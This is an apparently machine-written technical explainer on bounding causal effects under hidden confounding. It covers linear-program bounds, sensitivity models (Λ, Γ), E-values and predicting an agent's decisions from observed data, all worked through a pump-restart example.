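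To find such limits systematically, Balke and Pearl sort people into *response types*. A person's outcome can depend on the drug in four ways: always an ulcer, never, only with the drug, or only without it. Their use of the drug can also depend on the sample in four ways, which makes 16 types in all. The unknowns are the shares of the population in each type. The shares can't be negative and must add up to one, and each percentage in the table is a sum of some of them. The effect of the drug is the share who get an ulcer only with it minus the share who get one only without it.

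Finding the largest and smallest values of such a sum under these constraints is a *linear program*, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. Without an instrument there are only eight types, and the program returns Manski's bounds. Further assumptions add constraints. For example, assuming that the action harms nobody sets the share harmed to zero.

The same program can also bound the probability that the drug caused a person's ulcer. The plaintiff in the lawsuit had received a sample, taken it and developed an ulcer. Among people like him, at most 7% would have developed an ulcer without the drug. PeptAid therefore caused at least 93% of the ulcers in this group, even though it lowers the risk for the population as a whole. Balke and Pearl chose the numbers to produce this contrast, and real data will rarely give such narrow ranges.

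#### Causal diagrams

A *causal diagram* has an arrow from each factor to everything it directly influences. Each missing arrow is an assumption, and these assumptions narrow the bounds. The diagram for the control rooms has an arrow from the room to the restart but none from the room to the failure.

Some diagrams reduce the range to a single value despite hidden confounding. Front-door identification does this when a recorded intermediate step carries the action's whole effect. For example, a restart might break a pump only by causing a pressure surge that the utility measures. If the hidden factor influenced the surge only through the decision to restart, a large enough log would determine the action risk. But a pump that sounds wrong may well surge more when restarted, which would make both the diagram and the result wrong.

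Zhang and colleagues extend response types to any diagram whose recorded variables have finitely many values. They prove that any hidden factor can be replaced by one with finitely many states without changing any answer. When a diagram has several independent hidden factors, the probability of a combination of their states is the product of the individual states' probabilities, so the constraints become polynomials.

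Polynomial programs are harder to solve than linear ones. A search may stop at a local optimum, and Balke and Pearl warn that this gives false bounds. The resulting range is too narrow because it leaves out the worst case, so it can understate the risk. Zhang and colleagues approximate the bounds by random sampling instead.

#### A network trained to output bounds

In *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (August 2026), Bellot and Dhir replace the separate calculation for each problem with one neural network. They generate random causal models, draw records from each, and train the network to predict the true answer to a causal question from the records alone. Because models with different answers can produce the same records, the network learns to spread its prediction over all the answers that fit the records. The ends of this spread serve as the bounds.

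In tests with two yes-or-no variables and 400 records, the network and Zhang and colleagues' sampling method both gave ranges 0.63 wide on average, with full coverage. The network took 25 milliseconds and the sampler 1.5 seconds. In a test with three variables, one of them an instrument, the network's ranges were narrower than the sampler's (0.47 against 0.60 with 400 records), but their coverage was 90% with only 10 records. Bellot and Dhir have not tested larger systems, and their proof that the bounds are correct applies only in the limit of unlimited data, with a sufficiently powerful network that has learned perfectly.

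For a safety judgement, the user would also have to take the full spread of the prediction. If the prediction is spread over the whole range of possible answers, an interval that holds 95% of it leaves out part of the range, however many records there are, and that part may include the worst case. Bellot and Dhir state that a 95% interval will contain the whole range 95% of the time in large samples, but their proof is for an interval constructed for the range itself. The peak of the prediction also doesn't show which answer is most likely to be true, because with enough data the prediction's shape within the bounds depends only on how the training models were generated.

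*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to prefer explicit formulas where they exist. It compares networks trained to answer causal questions, using a benchmark that keeps the system fixed and changes only which variables the method can see. No network was best in every setting. For bounds, the most accurate end points came from using a general-purpose predictor for tabular data to estimate the observable quantities and explicit formulas for the causal step. People can check such formulas by hand, as with the pump log.

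### Predicting what an agent will do

The same reasoning applies to the agent itself. An observer who has watched an agent in one environment may want to know which decisions it will avoid once the environment changes. Bellot and colleagues treat the agent as if it acted on an internal causal model of the world. They use "beliefs" to mean the probabilities that this model implies, without claiming that the agent literally contains such a model. The observer can't see the model, and several models may fit the same behaviour.

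Two assumptions connect the agent's behaviour to its model. The competence assumption, which Bellot and colleagues call *grounding*, is that the model gives the correct probabilities for what follows each decision in the original environment. The optimality assumption is that the agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. The observer must also have records of the resulting utility. In this part, Y = 1 means a good outcome rather than a harm.

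The *preference gap* between decisions d and d* is the expected utility of d minus that of d*, according to the agent's model of the changed environment. An agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, d*, because some other decision has a positive gap over it in every model that fits the data. This is useful for safety if the ruled-out decision is dangerous. An agent is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

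Suppose the change fixes some variable Z at the value z. The observer knows how each decision turned out in cases where Z already had that value. In all other cases, the agent's model could predict anything. Let P_d be the probability under decision d in the original environment. For a yes-or-no outcome Y, the expected utility of d in the changed environment is therefore at least P_d(Y = 1, z) and at most P_d(Y = 1, z) + 1 − P_d(z). These are Manski's bounds with Z in place of the action.

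Theorem 1 also allows for a context c, meaning what the agent knows when it decides. For a yes-or-no outcome, it states that a grounded agent is weakly predictable in context c if and only if, for some pair of decisions d and d*,

P_d(Y = 1, c, z) / [P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z)] > [P_d*(Y = 1, c, z) + 1 − P_d*(z)] / [P_d*(c, z) + 1 − P_d*(z)]

The left side is the lowest expected utility that d could have, and the right side the highest that d* could have. The denominators are the largest probability that context c could have after the change. Without a context both denominators equal one, and the condition becomes

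P_d(Y = 1, z) + P_d*(Y = 0, z) > 1

In the simpler case, the preference gap of d over d* is at least the left side minus one. Unlike the range for the pumps, the range for this gap can exclude zero, because the observer knows how both decisions turn out in the original environment and only the change in Z is new. But the two probabilities can add up to more than one only if z already occurred in more than half of cases, averaged over the two decisions.

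#### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues imagine an AI system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, two of which have blood pressure Z = 1. Both of these types recover with treatment 1, but only one recovers with treatment 0. The system will be used for patients who also take a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to Z = 1.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
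|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 and recovered | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Z = 1 and did not recover | 0 | 0.2 |
| Possible expected utility once Z is fixed at 1 | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.8 |

The preference gap of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is at least 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The gap of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is at least 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

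Bellot and colleagues confirm this with two internal models that match on everything observed so far. In the first, treatment 1 would help 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 would help 20%. In the second, treatment 1 would help 40% and treatment 0 80%. A competent system could have learned either model, and an observer could not tell which from its past choices. Since only 40% of the original patients had Z = 1, no pattern of recoveries among them could have settled the question.

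If 90% of the original patients had had Z = 1, the result could be different. Suppose 80% of all patients would have Z = 1 and recover if everyone received treatment 1, while 40% would have Z = 1 and not recover if everyone received treatment 0. The gap in favour of treatment 1 would then be at least 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, and the observer could rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues also prove that the bounds may tighten if the agent is grounded in several environments.

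The observer needs to know what the change is. If all anyone knows is that blood pressure will arise in some different way, the lower limit on every preference gap is −1, the lowest possible value, so past behaviour rules out nothing. Some information about the new environment may help. If the observer and the system both know that 90% of the new patients will have Z = 1, the lower limit for those patients rises to −0.55 for treatment 1 over treatment 0 but stays at −1 for the reverse.

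#### If the agent is less competent or less consistent

An agent's beliefs may match the data only approximately, so Bellot and colleagues allow the agent's probability for any event to be wrong by up to 0.1. They sample many sets of beliefs within that tolerance and take the lowest preference gaps they find, which lowers the limits from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. Sampling can miss the worst case, as it does here, since lowering each relevant probability by the full 0.1, where it is not already zero, gives −0.6 and −0.9. If the observer can't say how far the agent's beliefs may be from the truth, the limits fall to −1.

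One way the optimality assumption can fail is that an agent may not reliably distinguish between options of similar value. The observer can then rule out a decision only if another is better by more than some margin λ in every model that fits. With a margin of 0.3, the guaranteed gap of 0.2 in the altered example would no longer rule out treatment 0.

The agent may also pursue a goal other than the utility the observer records. Suppose a patient with Z = 1 who recovers by the recorded measure also recovers by the agent's own measure with a probability of at least 0.9. The limits in the medical example are then −0.64 and −0.82. If there is no known connection between the two goals, both limits are −1.

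If an observer wrongly assumes competence or optimality, the calculation will not reveal the mistake, and the observer may rule out a decision that the agent goes on to take. Bellot and colleagues also note that the theory excludes systems with feedback, ignores sampling error, and does not cover an agent trained to refuse certain actions whatever their expected utility. The data must also include every decision under consideration. If an agent has always made the same choice, the data cannot show what the alternatives would have done, just as there is no record of what a restart would have done to the pumps the operators left alone.

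## Worst-case risk when hidden confounding is limited

The true risk reaches the Manski upper bound of 51% only if a restart would have broken every pump that the operators left alone, and operators are very unlikely to sort pumps that well. If an analyst can put a limit on how strongly a hidden factor influenced the operators' choices, the upper bound falls. Statisticians call such a limit a *sensitivity model*.

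### Γ and Λ

Two common limits, Γ and Λ, use odds. The odds of a restart are the probability that operators restarted a pump divided by the probability that they did not. A propensity of 50% means odds of 1, and a propensity of 90% means odds of 9.

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed Γ for studies that match similar cases. If two cases have the same recorded features, the odds that one receives the action are at most Γ times the odds for the other. Suppose an analyst pairs each restarted pump with one that the operators left alone. If Γ is 1, the two pumps in a pair were equally likely to be the restarted one. If Γ is 2, the probability that a given pump in the pair was the restarted one can be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

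Λ belongs to the *marginal sensitivity model*, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006. It is the largest factor by which the odds from the true propensity e* can differ from the odds from the nominal propensity e:

1/Λ ≤ [e*/(1 − e*)] ÷ [e/(1 − e)] ≤ Λ

If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. The nominal propensity in the pump log is 50%, so a Λ of 2 allows true propensities from a third to two thirds.

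Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, prove how the two limits are related. If Γ is at most 3, Λ is also at most 3, because the nominal propensity is an average of the true ones and so the nominal odds lie between the lowest and highest true odds. But a Λ of 3 allows a Γ of up to 9, because one pump's odds may be three times the nominal odds while another's are a third of them. For example, the true odds for the operators who listened to the pumps were 9 for a pump that sounded normal and 1/9 for one that sounded wrong, so Λ was 9 and Γ was 81.

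Authors do not use the symbols consistently. For example, *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (Baitairian, Sebastien and colleagues, 2026) uses Tan's model but writes its limit as Γ. A reader who mistook this limit for Rosenbaum's would think the paper allowed for less confounding than it does.

The value of Λ also depends on what the true propensity is conditioned on. Zhao and colleagues condition it on the potential outcome, as Kallus and Zhou do. Under this definition, the listening operators' odds were 0.2 for pumps that a restart would have broken and about 1.09 for the rest, so Λ was 5 instead of 9, and Γ was about 5.4 instead of 81. The numbers are smaller because the sound was an imperfect guide to the outcome, and most pumps that sounded wrong would have survived a restart. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse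 Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, note that the bounds for a given Λ are the same under either definition. But an engineer asked for a plausible Λ needs to know whether the propensity is conditioned on the sound or on the outcome.

### Finding the worst case

An analyst who knew the true propensities could calculate the action risk from the restarted pumps alone by *inverse-propensity weighting*, in which each restarted pump counts as 1/e* pumps. When the operators listened, a restarted pump that sounded normal had a weight of 1/0.9, or 1.11, and one that sounded wrong had a weight of 1/0.1, or 10. Of the restarted pumps that failed, 45 had sounded normal and 55 had sounded wrong. Their weights add up to 50 + 550 = 600, which is 6% of 10,000 pumps, the correct action risk.

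Without a record of the sound, the analyst knows only that each weight lies in an interval:

1 + (1/Λ) × (1 − e)/e ≤ 1/e* ≤ 1 + Λ × (1 − e)/e

For the pumps, e is one half, so each weight is between 1 + 1/Λ and 1 + Λ. The weights must also average 2, since the 5,000 restarted pumps have to represent exactly 10,000.

The highest possible risk comes from giving the largest weights to the pumps that failed. There were 100 of them, so

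highest action risk = 100 × (1 + Λ) / 10,000 = 1% × (1 + Λ)

At Λ = 2, each failed pump has a weight of 3, for a total of 300. The remaining 9,700 is divided among the 4,900 survivors, or about 1.98 each. This is within the permitted interval of 1.5 to 3, so the weights can average 2 as required, and the highest risk is 300 out of 10,000, or 3%.

The same result can be stated in terms of m, the failure rate that the pumps left alone would have had after a restart. Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021), in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*, use Bayes' rule to show that a limit on the odds of treatment is also a limit on the missing outcomes. Any given outcome can be at most Λ times as common among the cases that did not receive the action as among those that did, and at least 1/Λ times as common. If r is the observed failure rate after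 a restart, then

m ≤ Λr and m ≤ 1 − (1 − r)/Λ

For a rare harm, the left-hand limit is lower unless Λ is very large, so a Λ of 2 means that the pumps left alone would have failed at most twice as often as the restarted ones did. An engineer may find that easier to judge than an odds ratio.

The following table shows the ranges for several values of Λ. The baseline risk works the same way, with 4% in place of 1%.

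| Λ | True propensity | Action risk | Baseline risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 8% |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 1.5% to 3% | 6% to 12% |
| 4 | 20% to 80% | 1.25% to 5% | 5% to 20% |
| 5 | 17% to 83% | 1.2% to 6% | 4.8% to 24% |
| 9 | 10% to 90% | 1.1% to 10% | 4.4% to 40% |
| 49 | 2% to 98% | 1.02% to 50% | 4.1% to 53.1% |
| no limit | 0% to 100% | 1% to 51% | 4% to 54% |

The simple formula for the highest action risk holds up to Λ = 49. At that value, each failed pump has a weight of 50 and each survivor has the smallest weight allowed, so no more weight can be moved from survivors to failures. For larger Λ, the highest risk is 51% − 49%/Λ, which approaches the Manski bound of 51% as Λ grows.

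### The tipping points in the pump log

The threshold judgement that the action risk is below 3% stops holding at Λ = 2, which is a fairly small amount of hidden confounding. Confounding is that strong if the operators' odds of restarting a pump that would break were half their odds of restarting the average pump.

The comparison with the baseline holds under more hidden confounding. The highest action risk is 1% × (1 + Λ) and the lowest baseline risk is 4% × (1 + 1/Λ), and both equal 5% when Λ is 4. Restarting every controller is therefore provably no riskier than restarting none if Λ is at most 4. Above 4, either could be riskier and still be consistent with the log. This threshold is the ratio of the two observed failure rates, 8% and 2%. It does not depend on the share of pumps that the operators restarted, as long as the harm is rare enough for the simple formula.

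This calculation compares the worst case for one action with the best case for the other. Dorn and Guo prove that the two can occur together under the marginal sensitivity model, so pairing them is not too pessimistic. They do occur together for the operators who listened. With Λ defined by the outcome, the strength of their confounding was 5, and the true risks of 6% and 4.8% are exactly the extreme values in the table for Λ = 5.

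Under Rosenbaum's model, the odds that a pump left alone would have failed after a restart are at most Γ times the odds of failure for the restarted pumps. The action risk reaches 3% when Γ is about 2.04, and the comparison holds at least up to Γ = 4.26. It might hold a little further, because Dorn and Guo do not expect the two worst cases to be attainable together in this model.

The Λ that gives the same bound as a given Γ differs between groups. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (2022) shows that a Λ-type limit can reproduce the sharp bound under a Γ-type model, but only if the limit varies with the recorded features in a way that the analyst has to estimate from the data. For pumps that fail 2% of the time after a restart, a Γ of 2.04 gives the same upper bound as a Λ of 2. For a group that fails 20% of the time, the same Γ would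 match a Λ of about 1.7.

### Ruling out weights that contradict the log

The bound is too high if the weights aren't required to average correctly. Zhao and colleagues let each weight take any value in its interval, then divide by the total. For the pumps at Λ = 2, this gives each failed pump a weight of 3 and each survivor a weight of 1.5. The weights total 7,650, and the failures make up 300 of that, or 3.9%. But the restarted pumps should represent 10,000 pumps, not 7,650, so these weights can't be the true ones. The sharp bound is 3%. With the looser method, the threshold judgement would seem to fail at a Λ of about 1.5 instead of 2, and the bound would approach 100% instead of 51% as Λ grew.

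When the log records features, the weights must average correctly within every group of similar cases. Dorn and Guo illustrate this with a single feature X that is symmetric around zero and data in which half the cases at every value of X received the treatment. With Λ = 2, the limit on the odds allows true propensities of one third where X is negative and two thirds elsewhere. But these propensities don't fit the data, because two thirds of the cases with positive X would then have received the treatment, and only half did.

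Ignoring this can widen the range without limit. In Dorn and Guo's example, the outcome equals X plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sharp range for the average outcome under treatment is ±0.27, however much X varies. The looser range is at least √(σ² + 1) times as wide, where σ is the standard deviation of X, so it is more than three times as wide when σ is 3.

Requiring only that the weights average 2 over all restarted pumps can overstate the worst case. Suppose a restart always takes one model of pump out of service for 10 minutes and another for 20, and that both models are equally common and equally likely to be restarted. The average is 15 minutes, and no hidden factor can change that. At Λ = 2, however, the requirement still allows weights of 1.5 for the quick model and 2.5 for the slow one, so the highest average would appear to be 16.25 minutes.

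Dorn and Guo prove that one constraint can replace the infinitely many needed to check every possible grouping of the features. They call the resulting method *quantile balancing*. Among similar cases, the worst case gives the largest weight to outcomes above a cut-off. For a continuous outcome, a share 1/(Λ + 1) of the treated cases lies above it, which is the worst third at Λ = 2. The analyst estimates the cut-off for each combination of features, then requires its weighted average among the treated cases to equal its average in the whole population. In the example above, the cut-off is 10 minutes for one model and 20 for the other, so its weighted average has to be 15 and the false range disappears.

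If the analyst estimates the cut-offs badly, the range in a large sample is too wide rather than too narrow, which is the safer error for a safety bound. The method's range always lies within the one from Zhao and colleagues and is nearly always narrower.

Dorn and Guo's statistical guarantees are for continuous outcomes. For a yes-or-no harm, Dorn and colleagues provide the formula for m given earlier. The analyst estimates the failure rate and the nominal propensity, applies the formula within each group, and then averages over groups. In a large enough sample, the bounds are sharp if the failure rate estimates are right. If only the propensity estimates are right, the bounds are still valid but may be too wide.

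Looser bounds also lead to different decisions. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* that Kallus and Zhou's method for choosing decision rules is overly cautious because it relies on a loose bound. They replace that bound with the sharp one.

### Adding an instrument

An instrument can rule out further weights. In the earlier example of the lenient and strict control rooms, suppose Λ limits the confounding within each room. Operators in the strict room restarted 40% of pumps, and 1% of the restarted pumps failed, so the action risk is at most 0.4% + 0.6% × Λ. Operators in the lenient room restarted 60%, and 2.67% of the restarted pumps failed, so the action risk is at least 1.6% + 1.07%/Λ.

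Random routing makes the action risk the same in both rooms. But at Λ = 1, the risk would be 1% based on the strict room's records and 2.67% based on the lenient room's. The two limits are compatible only if Λ is at least 2.67. If the rooms are a valid instrument, and sampling error is ignored, there must therefore have been hidden confounding of at least this strength.

The instrument also lowers the upper bound. The strict room's upper bound reaches 3% only when Λ is 4.33, so the threshold judgement holds under more confounding than before, when a Λ of 2 overturned it. The comparison with the baseline holds up to a Λ of about 7.5. These values are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because limiting the odds within each room is a different assumption from applying the same limit to the pooled log.

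Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) develop this combination in *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* and give the same warning about comparing values of Λ. They use an imaginary drug trial in which 30% of the control group obtain the drug and 30% of the treatment group never take it. If random allocation is used as an instrument and confounding is not limited, the drug's effect on the success rate is between −12 and +48 percentage points. If Λ is 1.6 in each group and the instrument's assumptions are dropped, the effect is between −5 and +32 points. Using both gives a range of +13 to +29 points, so the drug helps. The two separate ranges and their overlap all include zero, so they could not have shown this.

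### Sampling error

The bounds so far treat the observed failure rates as exact, but 100 failures in 5,000 restarts could easily have been 90 or 110. The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on this 2% rate is about 2.33%. With this figure, the highest action risk becomes 1.16% × (1 + Λ), which reaches 3% when Λ is about 1.6. Allowing for sampling error therefore removes about two fifths of the distance between no hidden confounding (Λ = 1) and the original tipping point of 2.

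The comparison's tipping point drops less. It is the ratio of the two failure rates, which has a one-sided 95% limit of about 3.3 instead of 4.

Sampling error can make a similar difference in real data. Dorn and Yap (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators*, examine municipalities in Bavaria, where passing a population threshold enlarges the local council. Some councils appear to have manipulated which side of the threshold they fell on. A hidden variable that changed the odds of manipulation 2.71-fold could reduce the estimated effect of a larger council on spending to zero. A 2.1-fold change is enough to bring zero inside the confidence interval.

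When the log contains many features, there is no simple formula for the confidence limit. An analyst could in principle compute a confidence interval for every permitted set of weights and take the most extreme end points, but Zhao and colleagues consider this infeasible because the standard error depends on the weights in a complicated way. They use a *percentile bootstrap* instead. The computer draws a new log of 10,000 cases at random from the original, with replacement, re-estimates the nominal propensities, and finds the worst-case risk for that log. After many repetitions, the upper confidence limit is the value that 95% of the results fall below.

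This works because finding the worst case inside each resampled log gives a limit at least as high as the slower method would. The worst-case weights always switch from the largest to the smallest at some cut-off in the outcome, so the computer can find them quickly by sorting the cases by outcome and trying each cut-off.

The guarantee is for large samples. In simulations with 200 cases, Zhao and colleagues' 90% intervals had the right coverage when propensities were moderate, but they contained the whole range too rarely when some propensities were close to zero, and the shortfall grew with Λ. Dorn and Guo's narrower bounds leave less room for error. With 500 simulated cases and a correct model of the cut-offs, their 90% intervals contained the whole range 85.4% of the time, while the intervals from the looser method always did. For a safety judgement based on a few hundred cases, some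 of the looser method's excess width may be worth keeping.

Dorn and colleagues derive a standard error for the bound itself, which avoids resampling. The upper 95% limit is the estimated bound plus 1.645 standard errors. In large samples, this limit remains valid even when the estimated cut-offs are wrong.

Λ may have to allow for errors in the propensity model as well as sampling error. If an analyst estimates the nominal propensities with a simple model such as logistic regression, Zhao and colleagues define Λ relative to the model's best possible fit. Λ then has to cover the model's errors as well as the hidden factor, which makes it harder to choose.

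Records may also end early. If a technician takes a pump out of service six hours after a restart, nobody knows whether it would have failed within the day. Baitairian and colleagues extend the sharp bounds to this kind of data, assuming that the hidden factor does not affect when a record ends. This assumption would fail if technicians removed pumps that sounded wrong.

### When operators rarely took the action

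The pump log is favourable because the operators restarted half the pumps. For a nominal propensity e and an observed failure rate r, the highest action risk is r × (e + (1 − e)Λ). If the operators had restarted only 100 of the 10,000 pumps and 2 had failed, the highest risk would be almost 4% at Λ = 2 and would reach the 3% threshold at a Λ of about 1.5. Sampling error would be a bigger problem. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 6%, so the log would not be enough to conclude that the risk was below 3%, even without hidden confounding.

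The same problem can arise within a group. If operators restarted only one in a hundred pumps of an old model, each restarted pump has a nominal weight of 100. At Λ = 2, its weight could be anywhere from 50.5 to 199, so a single failure could count as 199 failures.

A true propensity of zero is harder to detect than a low nominal propensity, which an analyst can see in the log. Suppose the operators never restarted a pump with a hot casing, and the log doesn't record temperature. This violates *overlap*, the condition that every case had some chance of each action. No finite Λ describes the operators' choice, because the odds of restarting a hot pump are zero.

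A finite Λ can then be badly misleading. If none of the 5,000 restarted pumps had failed, the upper bound on the action risk would be zero for every finite Λ. Even allowing for sampling error, the bound would stay below 3% until Λ reached about 99. Yet every hot pump might break if the agent restarted it. The model's assumption that the operators restarted some pumps of every kind rules this out.

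*Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (Cui and Li, 2025) relaxes both assumptions. It applies Λ to all but a share δ of the cases in each group and places no limit on the rest, whose true propensities may be zero or one. For the pumps, this raises the limit on m from 2% × Λ to δ + 2% × Λ, so when harm is rare, even a few exceptions can raise the limit by a large proportion. A δ of 1%, or 50 of the 5,000 pumps left alone, lowers the tipping point for the 3% threshold from 2 to 1.5. With a δ of 2%, the worst-case risk reaches the threshold even if Λ is 1 for all the other pumps.

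This extension works for the action risk because the worst possible outcome is that the pump fails. When an outcome has no upper limit, such as a repair bill, a few unrestricted cases could raise the average to any level. Cui and Li therefore estimate the *overlap-weighted* effect, which weights each case by e*(1 − e*). This weight is largest when the operators were equally likely to act or not, and zero when their choice was certain.

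Doctors often want this average because it describes the patients about whom they disagree. It is less suitable for deciding whether an agent may restart every controller, because it leaves out the hot pumps, which may be the most dangerous. It would suit an agent that restarts only pumps for which an operator might have approved the restart, provided the agent could tell which pumps those are.

Cui and Li compute the range by linear programming and require the weights to balance recorded features between the two groups. These requirements narrow the range, but they create more equations than unknowns, so a resampled log may have no exact solution. Their *augmented* percentile bootstrap therefore loosens the limits on confounding very slightly in each resampled log, and they prove that the resulting confidence limits are still valid in large samples.

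Another option is to remove the upper limit on the weights. Dorn and Yap give formulas that remain valid when the largest permitted weight is infinite, so they cover the whole range from no hidden confounding to the Manski bounds. An analyst who can't rule out a true propensity of zero can still use an upper limit on the propensities to set a lower limit on the weights.

### Limiting the effect on the outcome instead

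Γ and Λ limit how strongly a hidden factor affected the choice of action, but not how strongly it affects the outcome. In the worst case, the hidden factor perfectly predicts which restarted pumps fail. An analyst can instead limit the factor's effect on the outcome and make no assumption about its effect on the choice.

One such limit is Peña's cap M, the highest failure rate of any kind of pump after a restart. With M at 11%, the action risk is at most 6.5%, even if the operators sorted the pumps perfectly by kind. A limit on the choice gives a looser bound here, because the operators who listened had a Λ of 9 with respect to the sound, which allows an action risk of up to 10%. If the operators had only glanced at the pumps and Λ were 1.5, the limit on the choice would give a bound of 2.5%, much tighter than the 6.5% from the cap.

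The analyst can also apply both limits at once. In the pump log, m is then at most 2% × Λ or M, whichever is lower. An M of 4% allows the same action risk as a Λ of 2.

Some older methods assume a particular difference between the missing outcomes and the observed ones, for example that the pumps left alone would have failed exactly 3 percentage points more often after a restart than the restarted pumps did. Zhao and colleagues note that this makes estimation easy, because each assumed difference gives a single answer with an ordinary confidence interval. They object that analysts usually try only a few forms of the difference and hope that these represent the rest. This matters less for the pumps, where a single number describes the difference, than for a log with many features, where the difference could vary between groups.

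A limit on the difference has an advantage over Λ when failures are very rare, because multiplying an observed failure rate of zero leaves it at zero, while adding 3 percentage points raises it to 3%. Dorn and colleagues mention a more general version for other kinds of outcome, which limits the *Wasserstein distance* between the missing and observed outcomes. This distance measures how far, on average, one set of outcomes would have to shift to match the other.

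In *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders*, Jun and Zincenko (2026) object that a limit on the odds is hard to interpret, and instead limit the number of hidden types in the population, such as levels of skill among workers. They assume that each type's outcomes follow a bell curve around its own average, so the number of curves mixed together in each group can be inferred from the data. In a data set on job training, the records were compatible with two to four types. With two types, the average effect of the training had only two possible values, 0.28 and 0.56. With three or more, the range of possible values was as wide as a version of the Manski bounds.

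The number of types is easy to explain, but the analyst would need to know it exactly, because in this example the answer changes completely between two types and three. The method also can't be applied directly to a yes-or-no harm. A mix of pumps that fail at 1% and pumps that fail at 11% has a single overall failure rate, and the analyst can't tell from that rate how many types are in the mix.

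The better model depends on what the utility knows. It can defend a limit on Γ or Λ if it knows how the operators decided, for instance because they followed a written rule and had only a few seconds for each proposal. It should limit the outcome if engineers have tested restarts on pumps in poor condition and know how often the worst kind fails. Limiting the outcome is also safer when the operators' choices may have been nearly automatic, since Λ could then be extremely large even if the hidden factor had little effect on whether a pump broke.

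## Reporting how strong the confounder would have to be

For the pump log, the threshold judgement fails at a Λ of 2 and the comparison at a Λ of 4. An engineer judging whether a hidden factor was that strong may not think in odds. Epidemiologists usually describe the tipping point with risk ratios. They ask how much more common the factor would have to be in one group than in the other, and how much it would have to raise the risk.

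### Cornfield's argument about smoking

In a study by Hammond and Horn, smokers developed lung cancer 10.73 times as often as non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that smoking might not be the cause, because a genetic factor could lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out how strong such a factor would have to be to explain the difference by itself.

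Suppose smoking has no effect. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene, p₀ the share of non-smokers who carry it, and γ the number of times by which the gene multiplies the risk of cancer. The ratio of the two groups' cancer rates is then

[1 + (γ − 1)p₁] / [1 + (γ − 1)p₀]

As γ grows, this ratio rises towards p₁/p₀ but never exceeds it. Even a gene that caused every case of lung cancer would therefore have to be at least 10.73 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, a condition known as *Cornfield's inequality*. The ratio can't exceed γ either, so the gene would also have to multiply the risk by at least 10.73. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2015) credits this second condition to Schlesselman.

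In the pump log, restarted pumps failed less often than those left alone, so we invert the ratio. The pumps left alone failed 4 times as often. If restarting has no effect, some hidden factor must be at least 4 times as common among the pumps left alone and must make failure at least 4 times as likely.

### The bias factor and the E-value

Meeting both conditions is not enough, because each of them assumes that the other association is unlimited. Ding and VanderWeele combine the two. Suppose a hidden factor is at most a times as common in one group as in the other, so that p₀ is at least p₁/a. The ratio above is largest when p₀ equals p₁/a and p₁ equals 1, which gives

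B = aγ / (a + γ − 1)

B is the *bias factor*, the most that such a hidden confounder can distort a risk ratio. This derivation assumes a single yes-or-no confounder that multiplies the risk equally under both actions. Ding and VanderWeele prove that the same limit holds without those assumptions, for any number of hidden confounders with any number of levels, where a and γ are the largest ratios between any two levels. The limit is also sharp, meaning that for any a and γ some confounder reaches it.

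Nine in ten of the pumps left alone sounded wrong to the operators, compared with one in ten of the restarted ones, so a was 9. Pumps that sounded wrong failed 11 times as often as the others, so γ was 11. B is then 99/19, or 5.2, and the true risk ratio could be as high as 0.25 × 5.2 = 1.30. The true ratio was 6%/4.8%, or 1.25.

For smoking, a gene that only just met both of Cornfield's conditions would have a bias factor of 5.63. Smokers would still have at least 1.91 times the risk of non-smokers, so the gene would not explain the association away.

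*The impossible confounder*, which applies Cornfield's reasoning to COVID-19 vaccines, uses a looser rule that requires only the product of the two ratios to be at least as large as the observed risk ratio. For an observed ratio of 4, a factor with both ratios at 2 passes this test, although its bias factor is only 1.33. The looser rule therefore makes results look easier to explain away than they are.

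To get a single number from the bias factor, VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, set the two ratios equal. If both are E and the observed risk ratio is R, then E²/(2E − 1) = R, and solving for E gives

E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))

If R is below 1, the analyst inverts it first. The E-value for smoking is 20.95. For the pump log it is 4 + √12, or about 7.5.

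VanderWeele and Ding's example is a study in which formula-fed infants died of respiratory infections 3.9 times as often as breastfed ones. The investigators had not adjusted for the mothers' smoking. If smoking were twice as common among mothers who used formula and multiplied the infants' risk by 4, B would be 1.6, and the true ratio would still be at least 2.4. The E-value is 7.26, so smoking would need much stronger associations with formula feeding and infant death than these to explain the whole difference.

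### Why the E-value is larger than the tipping point for Λ

The ratio a and the limit Λ measure the same thing. By Bayes' rule, if pumps of some kind are 9 times as common among those left alone as among those restarted, their odds of a restart are a ninth of the nominal odds. The E-value for the comparison is 7.5, but the tipping point for Λ is 4, because Λ does not limit how well the hidden factor predicts failure.

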